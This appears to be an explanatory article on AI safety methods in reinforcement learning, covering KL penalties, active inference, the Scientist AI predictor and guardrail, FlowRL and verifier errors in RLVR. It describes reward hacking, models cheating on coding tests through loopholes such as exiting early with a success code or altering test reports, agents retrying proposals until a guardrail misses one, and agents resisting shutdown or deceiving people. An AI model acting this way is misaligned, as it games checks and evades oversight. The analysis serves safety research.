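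Other researchers have studied when an agent should ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Even though some mistakes are permanent, the agent's average loss of reward and the fraction of steps on which it consults the mentor both tend to zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns from the mentor in one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act instead. He shows that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out what it could gain by acting. His positive result deteriorates exponentially as the number of features describing a situation grows, so it is of little use for an agent that reads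 and writes text.

An imitator that does not pursue reward at all is a different matter. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. This is consistent with their work on KL penalties. A model that falls silent once in 22,000 conversations does little harm when people simply sample from it, and the trouble starts when an optimizer seeks out that one conversation. (The Scientist AI proposal also tries to keep prediction apart from the pursuit of reward.)

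In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people cannot do. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first answer to this was that reward extrapolates further than behaviour, because a person can recognize that malaria has been cured, or a chess game won, without recognizing the intermediate steps as things he or she might do. The paper concedes much of this and claims only to offer a route to "decently-superhuman" performance that is not catastrophic. For a task like curing malaria, the pessimistic imitator would ask for help at exactly the steps where no person knows the answer.

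Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which differ only slightly from ordinary pictures but cause a classifier to make large errors. Defences against such images sometimes examine them at several scales, and the reader proposed doing the same with text by applying the KL penalty to summaries as well as to tokens. Each additional silence is a likely continuation of the transcript, so it adds little to the token-level penalty, but "a teacher ignores a student throughout a lesson" might be a very improbable summary. The reader noted that one would have to test whether a language model gives such summaries a low probability.

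## Two proposals for safer agents: active inference and the non-agentic predictor

The agents in the earlier sections start with a prior over behaviour, which reward then reweights. Active inference instead uses a prior to express the agent's goals, as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, removes goals from the inference, so that the system only estimates what is true. Supporters of each proposal expect it to be safer than a reward maximizer.

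### Expected free energy

Active inference began as a theory of the brain, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed in the 2000s. It holds that perception and action both reduce variational free energy, a measure of how poorly an agent's model of the world explains what it senses. The agent can revise its beliefs to fit the world or act so that the world fits its beliefs. When it plans, the observations have not happened yet, so it ranks plans by their expected free energy, G, and prefers low values. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form:

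G(plan) = −E[log C(o)] − E[KL(belief after o, belief before o)]

Here o is an observation, and E averages over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. C is the preferred distribution, which gives desirable observations a high probability. The first term favours plans that lead to such observations. The second favours plans from which the agent expects to learn more, as measured by the divergence between its beliefs before and after an observation.

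Reward returns as soon as a designer has to choose C. A common choice is C(o) = exp(r(o)/β)/Z, which makes log C equal to r/β minus a constant. Minimizing G is then the same as maximizing

expected reward + β·(expected information gain)

The temperature β now sets the price of information, meaning how much reward the agent will give up to learn one nat. (Wei writes λ for 1/β.)

Control as inference has no such term. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference to where each framework encodes value. Control as inference encodes it in the likelihood, through Levine's optimality variable, and leaves the model of the world unchanged, whereas active inference encodes it in the prior over observations. A control-as-inference agent therefore explores only by acting at random, while an active inference agent seeks out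 what it does not know. But active inference also biases the agent's model, which tends to predict that the agent's preferences will come true, whereas control as inference keeps the model separate from the agent's goals.

### A prior that does not restrain

The word "prior" can mislead here because it can refer to two different distributions. In KL-regularized training, the prior describes what the agent would do without reward, and training penalizes behaviour that is rare under it. Active inference instead uses a preferred distribution C over the outcomes the agent should achieve, so an exploit with a high score is probable under C.

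Active inference can also include a prior over plans. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) mentions this "habit" prior, along with a separate temperature for selecting actions, but omits both as inessential for its purposes. For safety, the habit prior matters a great deal. Take the three-answer example, in which the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If each answer leads to one certain observation, there is nothing to learn, and G is just −log C. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), multiplied by the habit prior if it has one. It then either takes the most probable plan, which is the standard method, or samples. At β = 1 the results are:

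| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit prior, most probable plan | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No habit prior, sampling | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Language model as habit prior, sampling | 76% | 23% | 0.6% |

The last row is the target distribution from the first section. An active inference agent can be as mild as a KL-regularized one, but only if it has the same prior over behaviour.

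*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that living systems maximize entropy rather than reward, under constraints that play "a reward-like role". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because among all policies with a given average reward, the one with the most entropy has probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), with β set to produce that average. If a designer requires an average proxy reward of 1.9 in the three-answer example, β must be 0.42, and the maximum-entropy policy chooses the exploit 91% of the time.

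### What the information term is worth

An ordinary reward maximizer also seeks information, but only when it expects to earn more reward by using it. For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sign shows which one. Reading the sign raises the agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, so the sign is worth 0.5.

The standard active inference agent cannot account for this value when it plans, because it compares fixed sequences of actions as if it would learn nothing along the way. "Read the sign, then open the left door" wins half the time, and so does "wait, then open the left door". Without the information term, the agent would give up no reward to read the sign. With the term, it will give up as much as 0.69β, because the sign provides log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. At β = 0.72 this limit matches the sign's actual value of 0.5. At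 β = 2 the agent would give up as much as 1.39 to read the same sign, and it would give up just as much to learn the result of a hidden coin toss that affects nothing.

Wei proves a general result of this kind, showing that the information term lowers the bound on the gap between an agent that plans with fixed action sequences and the best possible agent. The guaranteed improvement is small. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount of 1% per step, the term removes about 1% of the part of the bound that comes from ignoring future observations. The proof also assumes that the agent gains at least 2 nats of information at every step, whereas a yes/no answer provides at most 0.69. Wei describes the bounds as conservative, so the benefit in practice may be larger.

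Agents using newer versions of active inference account for future observations when they plan. The reward alone then leads them to value useful information correctly, so the extra term becomes a second goal. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task unless its preferences are sharp enough (low β). However, a low β also makes the agent pursue a flawed reward most single-mindedly.

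### When the preferences become sharp

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show that in the limit of zero temperature, the preferred distribution puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so they let it go to infinity.) If several plans tie, the agent picks one that leads to a greater variety of future states. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its environment responds to actions and infers the environment's state exactly.

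Even with perfectly sharp preferences, the standard agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy only when it looks one step ahead. Suppose one action earns 0.6 for certain. Another leads at random to one of two rooms, where the agent earns 1 if it uses the right key. It carries both keys and can see which room it is in, so it should go to the rooms. But the standard agent evaluates fixed plans, in which it chooses the key before seeing the room. Such a plan works only half the time, so the agent values the rooms at 0.5 and takes the 0.6.

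A newer scheme called sophisticated inference lets each later action depend on what the agent finds, so it assigns the rooms a value of 1. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of sharp preferences and over any finite number of steps, this scheme coincides with backward induction, the textbook method for computing optimal strategies.

The standard agent's restraint is a planning error, like that of the runner who avoided the ridge in the mountain race. It makes the agent miss harmless rewards as readily as harmful ones, and engineers who want a more capable agent will remove it. Da Costa and colleagues expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most tasks that involve maximizing reward.

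### Claims of caution

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call the framework "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They give two main reasons. A user can write the agent's goals explicitly into its model, and expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, which matter in applications such as robot-assisted surgery. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, explain the aversion to risk by rewriting G:

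G(plan) = KL(predicted outcomes, preferred outcomes) + ambiguity

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about what it will observe even if it knew the true state. The first part is a reverse KL divergence, so it penalizes plans that lead to outcomes with low probability under the preferred distribution.

An example shows how cautious this makes the agent. The preferred distribution gives a good outcome a probability of 0.9, an acceptable outcome 0.1, and a disaster one in a billion, and there is no ambiguity. A safe plan always leads to the acceptable outcome, so its G is log 10, or 2.3. A risky plan leads to the disaster 1% of the time and otherwise to the good outcome, so its G is only 0.26. The agent chooses the risky plan, and would do so as long as the chance of disaster was below about 12%.

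A preferred probability of one in a billion for disaster deters the agent less than it might seem to, because it enters G only through its logarithm. Lowering it to one in a billion billion still leaves the agent willing to accept a risk of about 6%. Lowering it to zero makes G infinite for every plan with any chance of disaster, which in most real situations is every plan. The agent's caution therefore depends on the scale of its preferences, which the designer has to get right, just as with a reward.

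The same group claims in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the paper's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some choice of model and preferences. If so, some active inference agents hack their rewards, and being an active inference agent doesn't show that an agent is safe. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) says that both active inference and model-based reinforcement learning agents can foresee dangerous states and plan around them. That ability comes from having a model of the world, so it doesn't give active inference an advantage over reward maximizers that also have one.

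In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes makes a broader criticism, directed at the theory from which active inference derives. He does not object to the hypothesis that parts of the brain perform approximate Bayesian inference, because that could turn out to be false, but he denies that the free energy principle makes a substantive claim of this kind. Proponents partly agree. *Possible Principles* describes its own starting point as the tautology that a system's most likely behaviour is the behaviour that best fits a model of how the system behaves. A principle that holds for every agent cannot separate safe agents from dangerous ones, so safety has to come from the particular model and preferences.

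Some proponents do specify preferences. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues suggest agents that learn other agents' models of the world and act to fulfil the preferences in those models. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model assigns to their observations, and harm as the negative of well-being. An agent's preferences could then assign exponentially more probability to low harm than to high harm.

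This measure is another proxy for welfare. The agent could raise it by giving people what they want, but also by changing their expectations to match what happens. The paper points out that the agent would by default look only as far ahead as the person does, so it might not protect that person from unforeseen dangers. It also acknowledges that an accurate model of other people can help an agent manipulate them, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. The proposal is conceptual, because agents that can learn models so different from their own do not yet exist.

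Wen addresses a different weakness of most active inference agents, their hard-to-read numerical tables. In his design, language models state beliefs and preferences in ordinary sentences, and preferences pass down a hierarchy of agents with human values at the top. This would make a bad preference easier to spot. The language models also assess expected free energy partly in words, so any guarantee from the mathematics would depend on how accurate those assessments are. Wen further claims that the drive to minimize surprise makes agents responsive to correction. Whether it does depends again on C, the preferred distribution. If C makes a finished task probable and a shutdown improbable, a plan that prevents the shutdown has the lower expected free energy.

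### Whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor

The second approach to safety begins with systems that only predict. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that a language model fine-tuned on human feedback with a KL penalty is still a predictor of text, but a conditioned one. A polite assistant's reply would then be the original model's forecast of what comes next, given evidence that a polite assistant wrote the text. Korbak and colleagues rely on the weaker result that the optimum of the fine-tuning objective is a posterior, which concerns only how probable the outputs are. The hypothesis also concerns how the network produces them.

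The hypothesis matters for safety because a predictor need not have goals. If it is true, the main question about a fine-tuned model is what it has been led to predict, and developers can try to choose conditions under which the predicted text would likely come from a harmless author. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this will become harder as developers ask for better work. A model asked for text that no human could write may predict the output of a powerful AI, possibly a dangerous one.

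A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the original model expects one text in a thousand on some subject to come from a deceptive AI and the rest to come from people. The AI's texts always reach a certain standard, and the people's reach it once in 10,000 times. Conditioning on the standard raises the share of texts from the AI to

0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 91%

The inference is correct and the model wants nothing, but its user would mostly receive the work of a deceptive author.

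If the hypothesis is only about output probabilities, it is nearly empty, because for any prior and any posterior with the same support, some reward turns one into the other, as shown in the first section. Every fine-tuned model, even one that sabotages a task once in a hundred attempts, is therefore its predecessor conditioned on something. To be informative, the hypothesis must include the claims that the condition is simple and recognizable, such as "people would approve of this text", and that the network still works by predicting.

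The first requirement can fail when the temperature β is too low, because a reward model's score divided by a very small β does not correspond to any plausible evidence. Training can also fail to reach the posterior, as it did in some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the numbers 1 and 2.

The requirement about the network's internal workings is harder to test because the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of outputs. A predictor of helpful text and an agent that gives helpful answers for its own reasons would receive the same penalty if they gave the same answers during training, but they could behave differently in situations that training never covered. The penalty discourages large departures from the predictor's outputs, which is some reason to expect small internal changes, but training could still produce such an agent.

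### Inference about theories

Scientist AI would avoid turning a predictor into an agent in the first place. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe a system that generates causal theories to explain data, then uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. LawZero, a non-profit organization that Bengio founded in 2025, aims to build it. In an idealized form, the inference is

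P(T | D) = P(T)·P(D | T)/P(D)

P(answer | D) = Σ P(T | D)·P(answer | T, D)

where T is a theory, D is the data, and the sum runs over all theories. The likelihood P(D | T) occupies the place that exp(r/β) has in the target distribution of control as inference. It measures how well a theory predicted what happened, and nobody's wishes affect it. There is also no temperature to choose, because P(D | T) is a real probability and Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once.

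A software patch shows the difference. Suppose that after some testing, the system assigns a 75% probability to the theory that the patch is sound and 25% to the theory that it has a serious flaw. A sound patch would cause an outage 1% of the time and a flawed one 80% of the time. The predicted chance of an outage is then 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 21%. If we instead assume that the deployment succeeds, as in control as inference, the probability of a flaw drops from 25% to 6%. This is the same optimism that made lucky dice rolls look probable in the gambling example. An active inference agent whose model is biased towards its preferences could make a similar mistake.

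The system in the original proposal has no persistent goals, and its only actions are to compute probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a theoretical scientist and contrast it with language models, which learn to predict what people write instead of modelling the world. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the approach as an architectural bet that developers can turn growing capability into better explanations and calibrated uncertainty instead of open-ended agency.

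*AI Safety* (2026) describes two features of how such a system, which it calls the Predictor, would learn. With the first, epistemic contextualisation, a company's statement that its product is safe enters the training data only as a statement the company made, not as a fact about the product. Suppose the company would claim safety 99% of the time if the product were safe and 90% if it weren't. The claim then raises the probability that the product is safe from 80% to only about 81.5%. A language model that imitates such statements would repeat the claim far more often than the evidence justifies.

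The other feature is consequence-invariant training, which aims to give the Predictor no incentive to bring about one outcome rather than another. Such an incentive can arise because forecasts can influence the events they describe. For example, a published forecast of a bank failure could start a run on the bank. Suppose a forecast of 50% would leave the true chance at 50%, while a forecast of 99% would frighten enough customers to raise it to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second would have a much better expected score under the usual logarithmic rule, with a loss of 0.06 nats compared with 0.69. A system trained to improve its score through the effects of its forecasts would learn to cause bank failures. Training that ignores those effects removes this incentive, although someone must still decide whether the system should predict what will happen if the forecast is published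 or if it isn't.

A neural network trained to approximate the idealized inference may not work the same way, a problem that also applies to the conditioning hypothesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recognizes that the system might acquire agentic properties, either unintentionally or because someone deliberately modifies it, and discusses how to reduce these risks.

### Acting on the predictions

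Forecasts are useful mainly because people act on them, so the obvious objection to Scientist AI is that optimization returns when they do. Whether it does depends on how people use the answers.

The simplest way to build an agent from the Predictor is to list many possible actions, predict the consequences of each, and take the action with the highest expected reward. This is an ordinary reward maximizer with an unusually good model of the world. Honest predictions don't help if the reward is a flawed proxy, because they will accurately identify the action that exploits the flaw. Searching over many actions also tends to find those whose consequences the Predictor gets wrong.

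A user could instead condition on a desired outcome, for example by asking what people probably did in a future where a disease had disappeared. This turns the Predictor back into control as inference, with the outcome in place of the optimality variable. The quantilizer's limit then applies, with the probability of the outcome in place of q. If the outcome had a 10% chance, no action becomes more than ten times as probable as in the Predictor's ordinary forecast. If the chance was one in a million, an action can become up to a million times as probable. Requests for likely outcomes are therefore fairly safe if the forecast rarely includes harmful actions, but requests for very unlikely outcomes are not. Asking repeatedly, starting each question from the previous answer, would weaken the limit in the same way as retraining a predictor on its own successes.

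Scientist AI's supporters emphasize its use as a guardrail. In the version *AI Safety* describes, a separate agentic system proposes an action, such as deploying the patch, and the Predictor estimates its likely consequences. People or another program can then block the action if the probability of harm is too high. With a limit of 1%, they would block the patch, which has an estimated 21% probability of harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that such a guardrail could in principle work with any agent, however its developers built it.

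The guardrail works much more like rejection sampling than maximization. If it blocks 10% of the proposals from a fixed source, no remaining action becomes more than about 1.11 times as probable as before. Values still affect which actions are blocked, through the definition of harm and the choice of limit, but the Predictor has no incentive to favour any particular action.

The agent that makes the proposals may have such a reason. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. It will almost certainly reject a single harmful plan, but if the agent can submit 1,000 different versions and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Training the agent to get its proposals approved would have a similar effect with fewer visible attempts. To keep the guardrail reliable, its operators would have to limit or record the attempts and keep its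 verdicts out of the agent's training.

*AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor. If a second check also misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of the Predictor's, the chance that any of the 1,000 versions passes both checks falls to 0.1%. The chance stays at 63% if both checks miss the same plans.

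## Reasoning models trained with and without a prior

Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach language models to reason. They give the model math and programming problems, check each answer with a program, and reward the answers that pass. Several teams have dropped the KL penalty from this training, so their objective contains no prior. Another team keeps the prior and presents its method as matching a distribution instead of maximizing reward.

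### Three reasons for dropping the penalty

The usual algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Its standard formula includes a KL penalty, but three teams set its coefficient β to zero in 2025, each for a different reason.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty suits RLHF, where developers want to adjust a model without moving it far. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is "not necessary". *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, adds that the penalty requires a copy of the original model. Mistral considered the extra computation unjustified because the trained model diverges substantially from the original even with the penalty.

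The third reason concerns safety more directly. A learned reward model is reliable only on texts like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those texts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule-based checker removes this concern. It adds that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve performance.

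A fixed rule can be wrong from the beginning, even though it does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Mistral's checker, for example, ran each program on 20 randomly chosen tests, so a program that fails only on other inputs would earn the full reward. The divergence of models despite the penalty is also weak evidence against having one, because it may only mean that β was too low. *DAPO* raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 30% to 50%, but it attributes the gain to five other changes and does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

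Recent work still differs on whether to keep the KL term. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in dropping it, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) keeps it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that open-instruct, an open-source training library, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps a KL term but measures divergence from a moving average of the policy. Because that average follows the policy, it resembles the periodic resets described earlier and limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

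*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several ways of coding the KL penalty do not produce the intended gradient, so two teams that report the same coefficient β may be training towards different targets.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves undecided

When β is exactly zero, every policy whose answers always pass is optimal. As β approaches zero, the target distribution approaches one of these policies, the prior restricted to passing answers in their original proportions.

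Suppose that in the three-answer example a checker passes both the good answer and the exploit. Together they make up 10% of the prior, so restricting the prior to them gives the same policy as the quantilizer with q = 0.1, with an average true value of 0.94. The quantilizer's limit also applies, with q replaced by p, the original model's pass rate on that problem, so no answer becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before. Even at zero temperature, a pass-or-fail reward therefore usefully limits how much more likely any answer can become, provided that the original model passes fairly often.

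The ceiling gives little protection on hard problems. If the original model solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 1,000, exploits make up 91% of passing answers under both the original model and the restricted prior.

A team that trains without a penalty gets this distribution only if training happens to select it from all the optimal policies. The team can instead put the prior into the target.

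### Matching a distribution to the reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, build an object step by step and aim to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x)/Z

where R must not be negative and Z is the sum of R over all objects. The name comes from a comparison with a fluid that enters at the start, divides at each choice, and delivers to each finished object an amount equal to its reward. If three objects have rewards of 1, 1 and 2, the total flow is 4, and a first step that leads only to the first two should receive half of it. Researchers have used the method to propose molecules for drugs, where a varied set of good candidates can be more useful than many copies of the best one.

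There may be many ways to assemble a molecule, and the general equations have to account for all of them. A text written from left to right can be built in only one way, so the condition for a correct flow reduces to Z·π(x) = R(x). Training takes the logarithm of each side and minimizes the squared difference, a method called trajectory balance. Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, which nobody can compute directly, so a second network estimates log Z.

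Proportionality does not protect against a wrong reward. If R were the proxy reward in the three-answer example, the ordinary answer would have probability zero, the good answer one third and the exploit two thirds, and the average true value would be −3.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply the method to reasoning models. They set R(x) = π0(x)·exp(15·r(x)), where the prior π0 is the frozen pretrained model. Before two refinements, their loss is

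(log Z + log π(x) − log π0(x) − 15·r(x))²

The loss is zero for every answer when π is the target distribution at temperature β = 1/15 (Zhu and colleagues write β for the 15). They prove that the loss has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as the reverse KL divergence from policy to target. By the identity in the first section, minimizing that divergence is the same as maximizing KL-regularized reward. They also rewrite their objective as reward plus the log prior plus entropy, which is J divided by β.

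The targets of FlowRL and RL without a penalty therefore belong to the same family, π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. FlowRL has a positive β. RL without a penalty has β = 0, where the objective doesn't determine how to divide probability among answers tied for the highest reward. Zhu and colleagues describe FlowRL as a fundamental shift away from reward maximization. That is a fair contrast with β = 0, but GRPO with its KL penalty already has a target with positive β. Their formula for GRPO includes the penalty, although they don't give the coefficient for their baseline runs.

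### The temperature in FlowRL

The two refinements make FlowRL's temperature much lower than 1/15. The first rescales the rewards in each group of eight answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A passing answer then scores about 2 more than a failing one when half of the group passes, and about 3 more when seven of the eight pass.

The second refinement divides both log-probabilities by the answer's length in tokens, L, because long answers otherwise made training unstable. Setting the refined loss to zero and solving for the policy gives

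π(x) = π0(x)·exp(L·(15·r̂(x) − log Z))

where r̂ is the rescaled reward. Among answers of equal length, the temperature is now 1/(15L). For answers of 1,000 tokens, this is 1/15,000, and a difference of 2 in rescaled reward multiplies the odds by exp(30,000).

At such a temperature, the target gives failing answers almost no probability. Among passing answers, it follows the prior with a tilt towards longer ones, because the factor that multiplies a passing answer's prior probability grows exponentially with the answer's length. FlowRL's target can still be varied, because the prior may include many ways to solve a problem and a pass-or-fail reward scores all passing answers equally. With the graded rewards of the three-answer example, the target would produce the exploit 99.997% of the time even at the nominal temperature of 1/15.

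### Benchmark and diversity results

Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with three standard algorithms. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column gives that model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems.

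| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | Programming, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% |

FlowRL has the best averages, but on the AMC 2023 contest, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. The paper's conclusion that FlowRL improves on GRPO across all tasks is therefore too strong. The larger model also did better on AIME 2024 with PPO than with FlowRL.

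GPT-4o-mini scored diversity by reading 16 attempts at each AIME problem and rating the variety of approaches from 1 to 5. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the most varied of the other methods. GPT-4o-mini was not asked to judge whether the approaches worked, so a mixture of good and bad ideas could also score well.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the target, because FlowRL also reweights answers that a slightly older version of the policy wrote. Without this reweighting, the 7B average fell to 26.7%, below all three baselines. Tripling the temperature, by cutting the weight on reward from 15 to 5, lowered the average to 31.3%. Doubling the weight to 30 gave 35.1%, almost as good as the original setting.

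### What keeps a model near its start without a penalty

A model trained with β = 0 still starts as the pretrained model, and it learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models trained this way, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term, with models that learned from a fixed set of answers (supervised fine-tuning). They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a simulated robot to pick up a can. When the two groups performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while the supervised models had lost much more.

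The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted this forgetting well. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues used the forward divergence, KL(π0, π), which predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse divergence in the toy problem.

Further experiments identified on-policy sampling as the cause. Training a model to imitate only its own correct answers kept it about as close to the original as GRPO did. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took its examples from another source, moved the model as far as supervised fine-tuning did. In the toy problem, the researchers could calculate which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement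 learning, which supports the view that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the optimal policy nearest to the starting policy. That policy is the restricted prior, if the model can represent it. Training without a prior would then give the same result as inference with a temperature approaching zero.

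The theorem treats training as a repeated cycle of keeping the passing answers and fitting the policy to them. Plain gradient ascent can behave differently. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 20% and 10% and a wrong one with 70%, and that training adjusts one score per answer, which a softmax converts into probabilities. Each correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common one's score rises faster. By the time 99% of answers pass, the ratio between their probabilities has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, and with further training it grows without limit.

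This collapse adds little to the divergence from the original model. The restricted prior, which keeps the 2:1 ratio, diverges from it by 1.2 nats, and a policy that always gives the more common answer diverges by 1.6 nats. A model can therefore stay close to its prior while losing most of its variety.

Clipping, the limit on each update mentioned earlier, slows the movement. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set factor within one round of updates. The usual factor is 1.2, but *DAPO* uses 1.28 to give rare reasoning steps more room, and *Magistral* uses between 1.26 and 1.28. The higher limit also gives rare exploits more room. At a factor of 1.2 per round, a token's probability takes 76 rounds to rise from one in a million to nearly one, and at 1.28 it takes 56.

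The length of training also matters, because a model cannot learn from an exploit it never tries. *DAPO* samples 8,192 answers per round, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would appear about once in 122 rounds, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance about once in 122,000. This delay grows in proportion to the exploit's rarity, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, so short training can protect well against extremely rare behaviour. The protection weakens if rewards for similar but more common behaviour make the exploit more likely, and it largely disappears once the model has found the exploit and begun to repeat it.

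The small movements that *RL's Razor* reports do not contradict the large ones that *DAPO* and *Magistral* describe. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they say the behaviour of frontier models remains unknown.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Staying near the prior is most useful when most of its answers that pass the verifier are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how this proportion changes during training. They use "hack" to mean a wrong answer that passes. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while hacks rise from 10% to 30% of passing answers, the reward increases but correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of all answers.

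Hacks can become more common during training in two ways. First, they contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of passing answers, so their influence increases with that share. Second, an update that favours correct answers over failing ones may happen to favour hacks even more, for instance if correct answers and hacks use the same programming technique. The second effect can also work against hacks, so they will not necessarily become more common.

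Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The record contains the model's answers, probabilities and gradients and the checker's verdicts. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the answers that pass the checker would leave the record unchanged, so an update that helps under one labelling does harm under the other. The result covers regularization, including a KL penalty, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of answers.

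This theorem covers the worst case, and a designer may know more than it assumes. If people have found that most of the original model's passing answers are correct, the ceiling of 1/p limits how common hacks can become under the restricted prior, but it cannot make them rarer. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some passing answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend.

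Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings that training tolerates verifier noise of up to 20% with findings that training amplifies hacking. Its own experiments trace part of this effect to parameters shared between prompts. Hacking increased when a shortcut worked on more prompts, but this increase disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The theoretical target has a separate posterior for each prompt, so it does not describe how a shortcut learned on one prompt spreads to others.

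In most experiments, the true reward of an individual answer is unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks where a program can compute it exactly. Training on an overly lenient checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication run, and significantly lower in most of them.

### Reward hacking at different KL coefficients

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is a prominent report of reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe two versions of the experiment. In one, the prompt described the available cheats. In the other, the model learned about them from synthetic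 documents before reinforcement learning began.

Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, say they do not know the details of Anthropic's post-training. Without knowing the KL coefficient, we cannot attribute the hacking to a missing penalty. Their reproduction with open models is more informative here because they varied the coefficient.

They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, using *DAPO*'s algorithm, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or alter the test report. The prompt included descriptions of these tricks and an instruction not to use them. The researchers chose problems so hard that a much stronger model solved only about 5%, which made hacking more consistent. The restricted prior may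 explain this effect, since honest solutions to such problems are rare.

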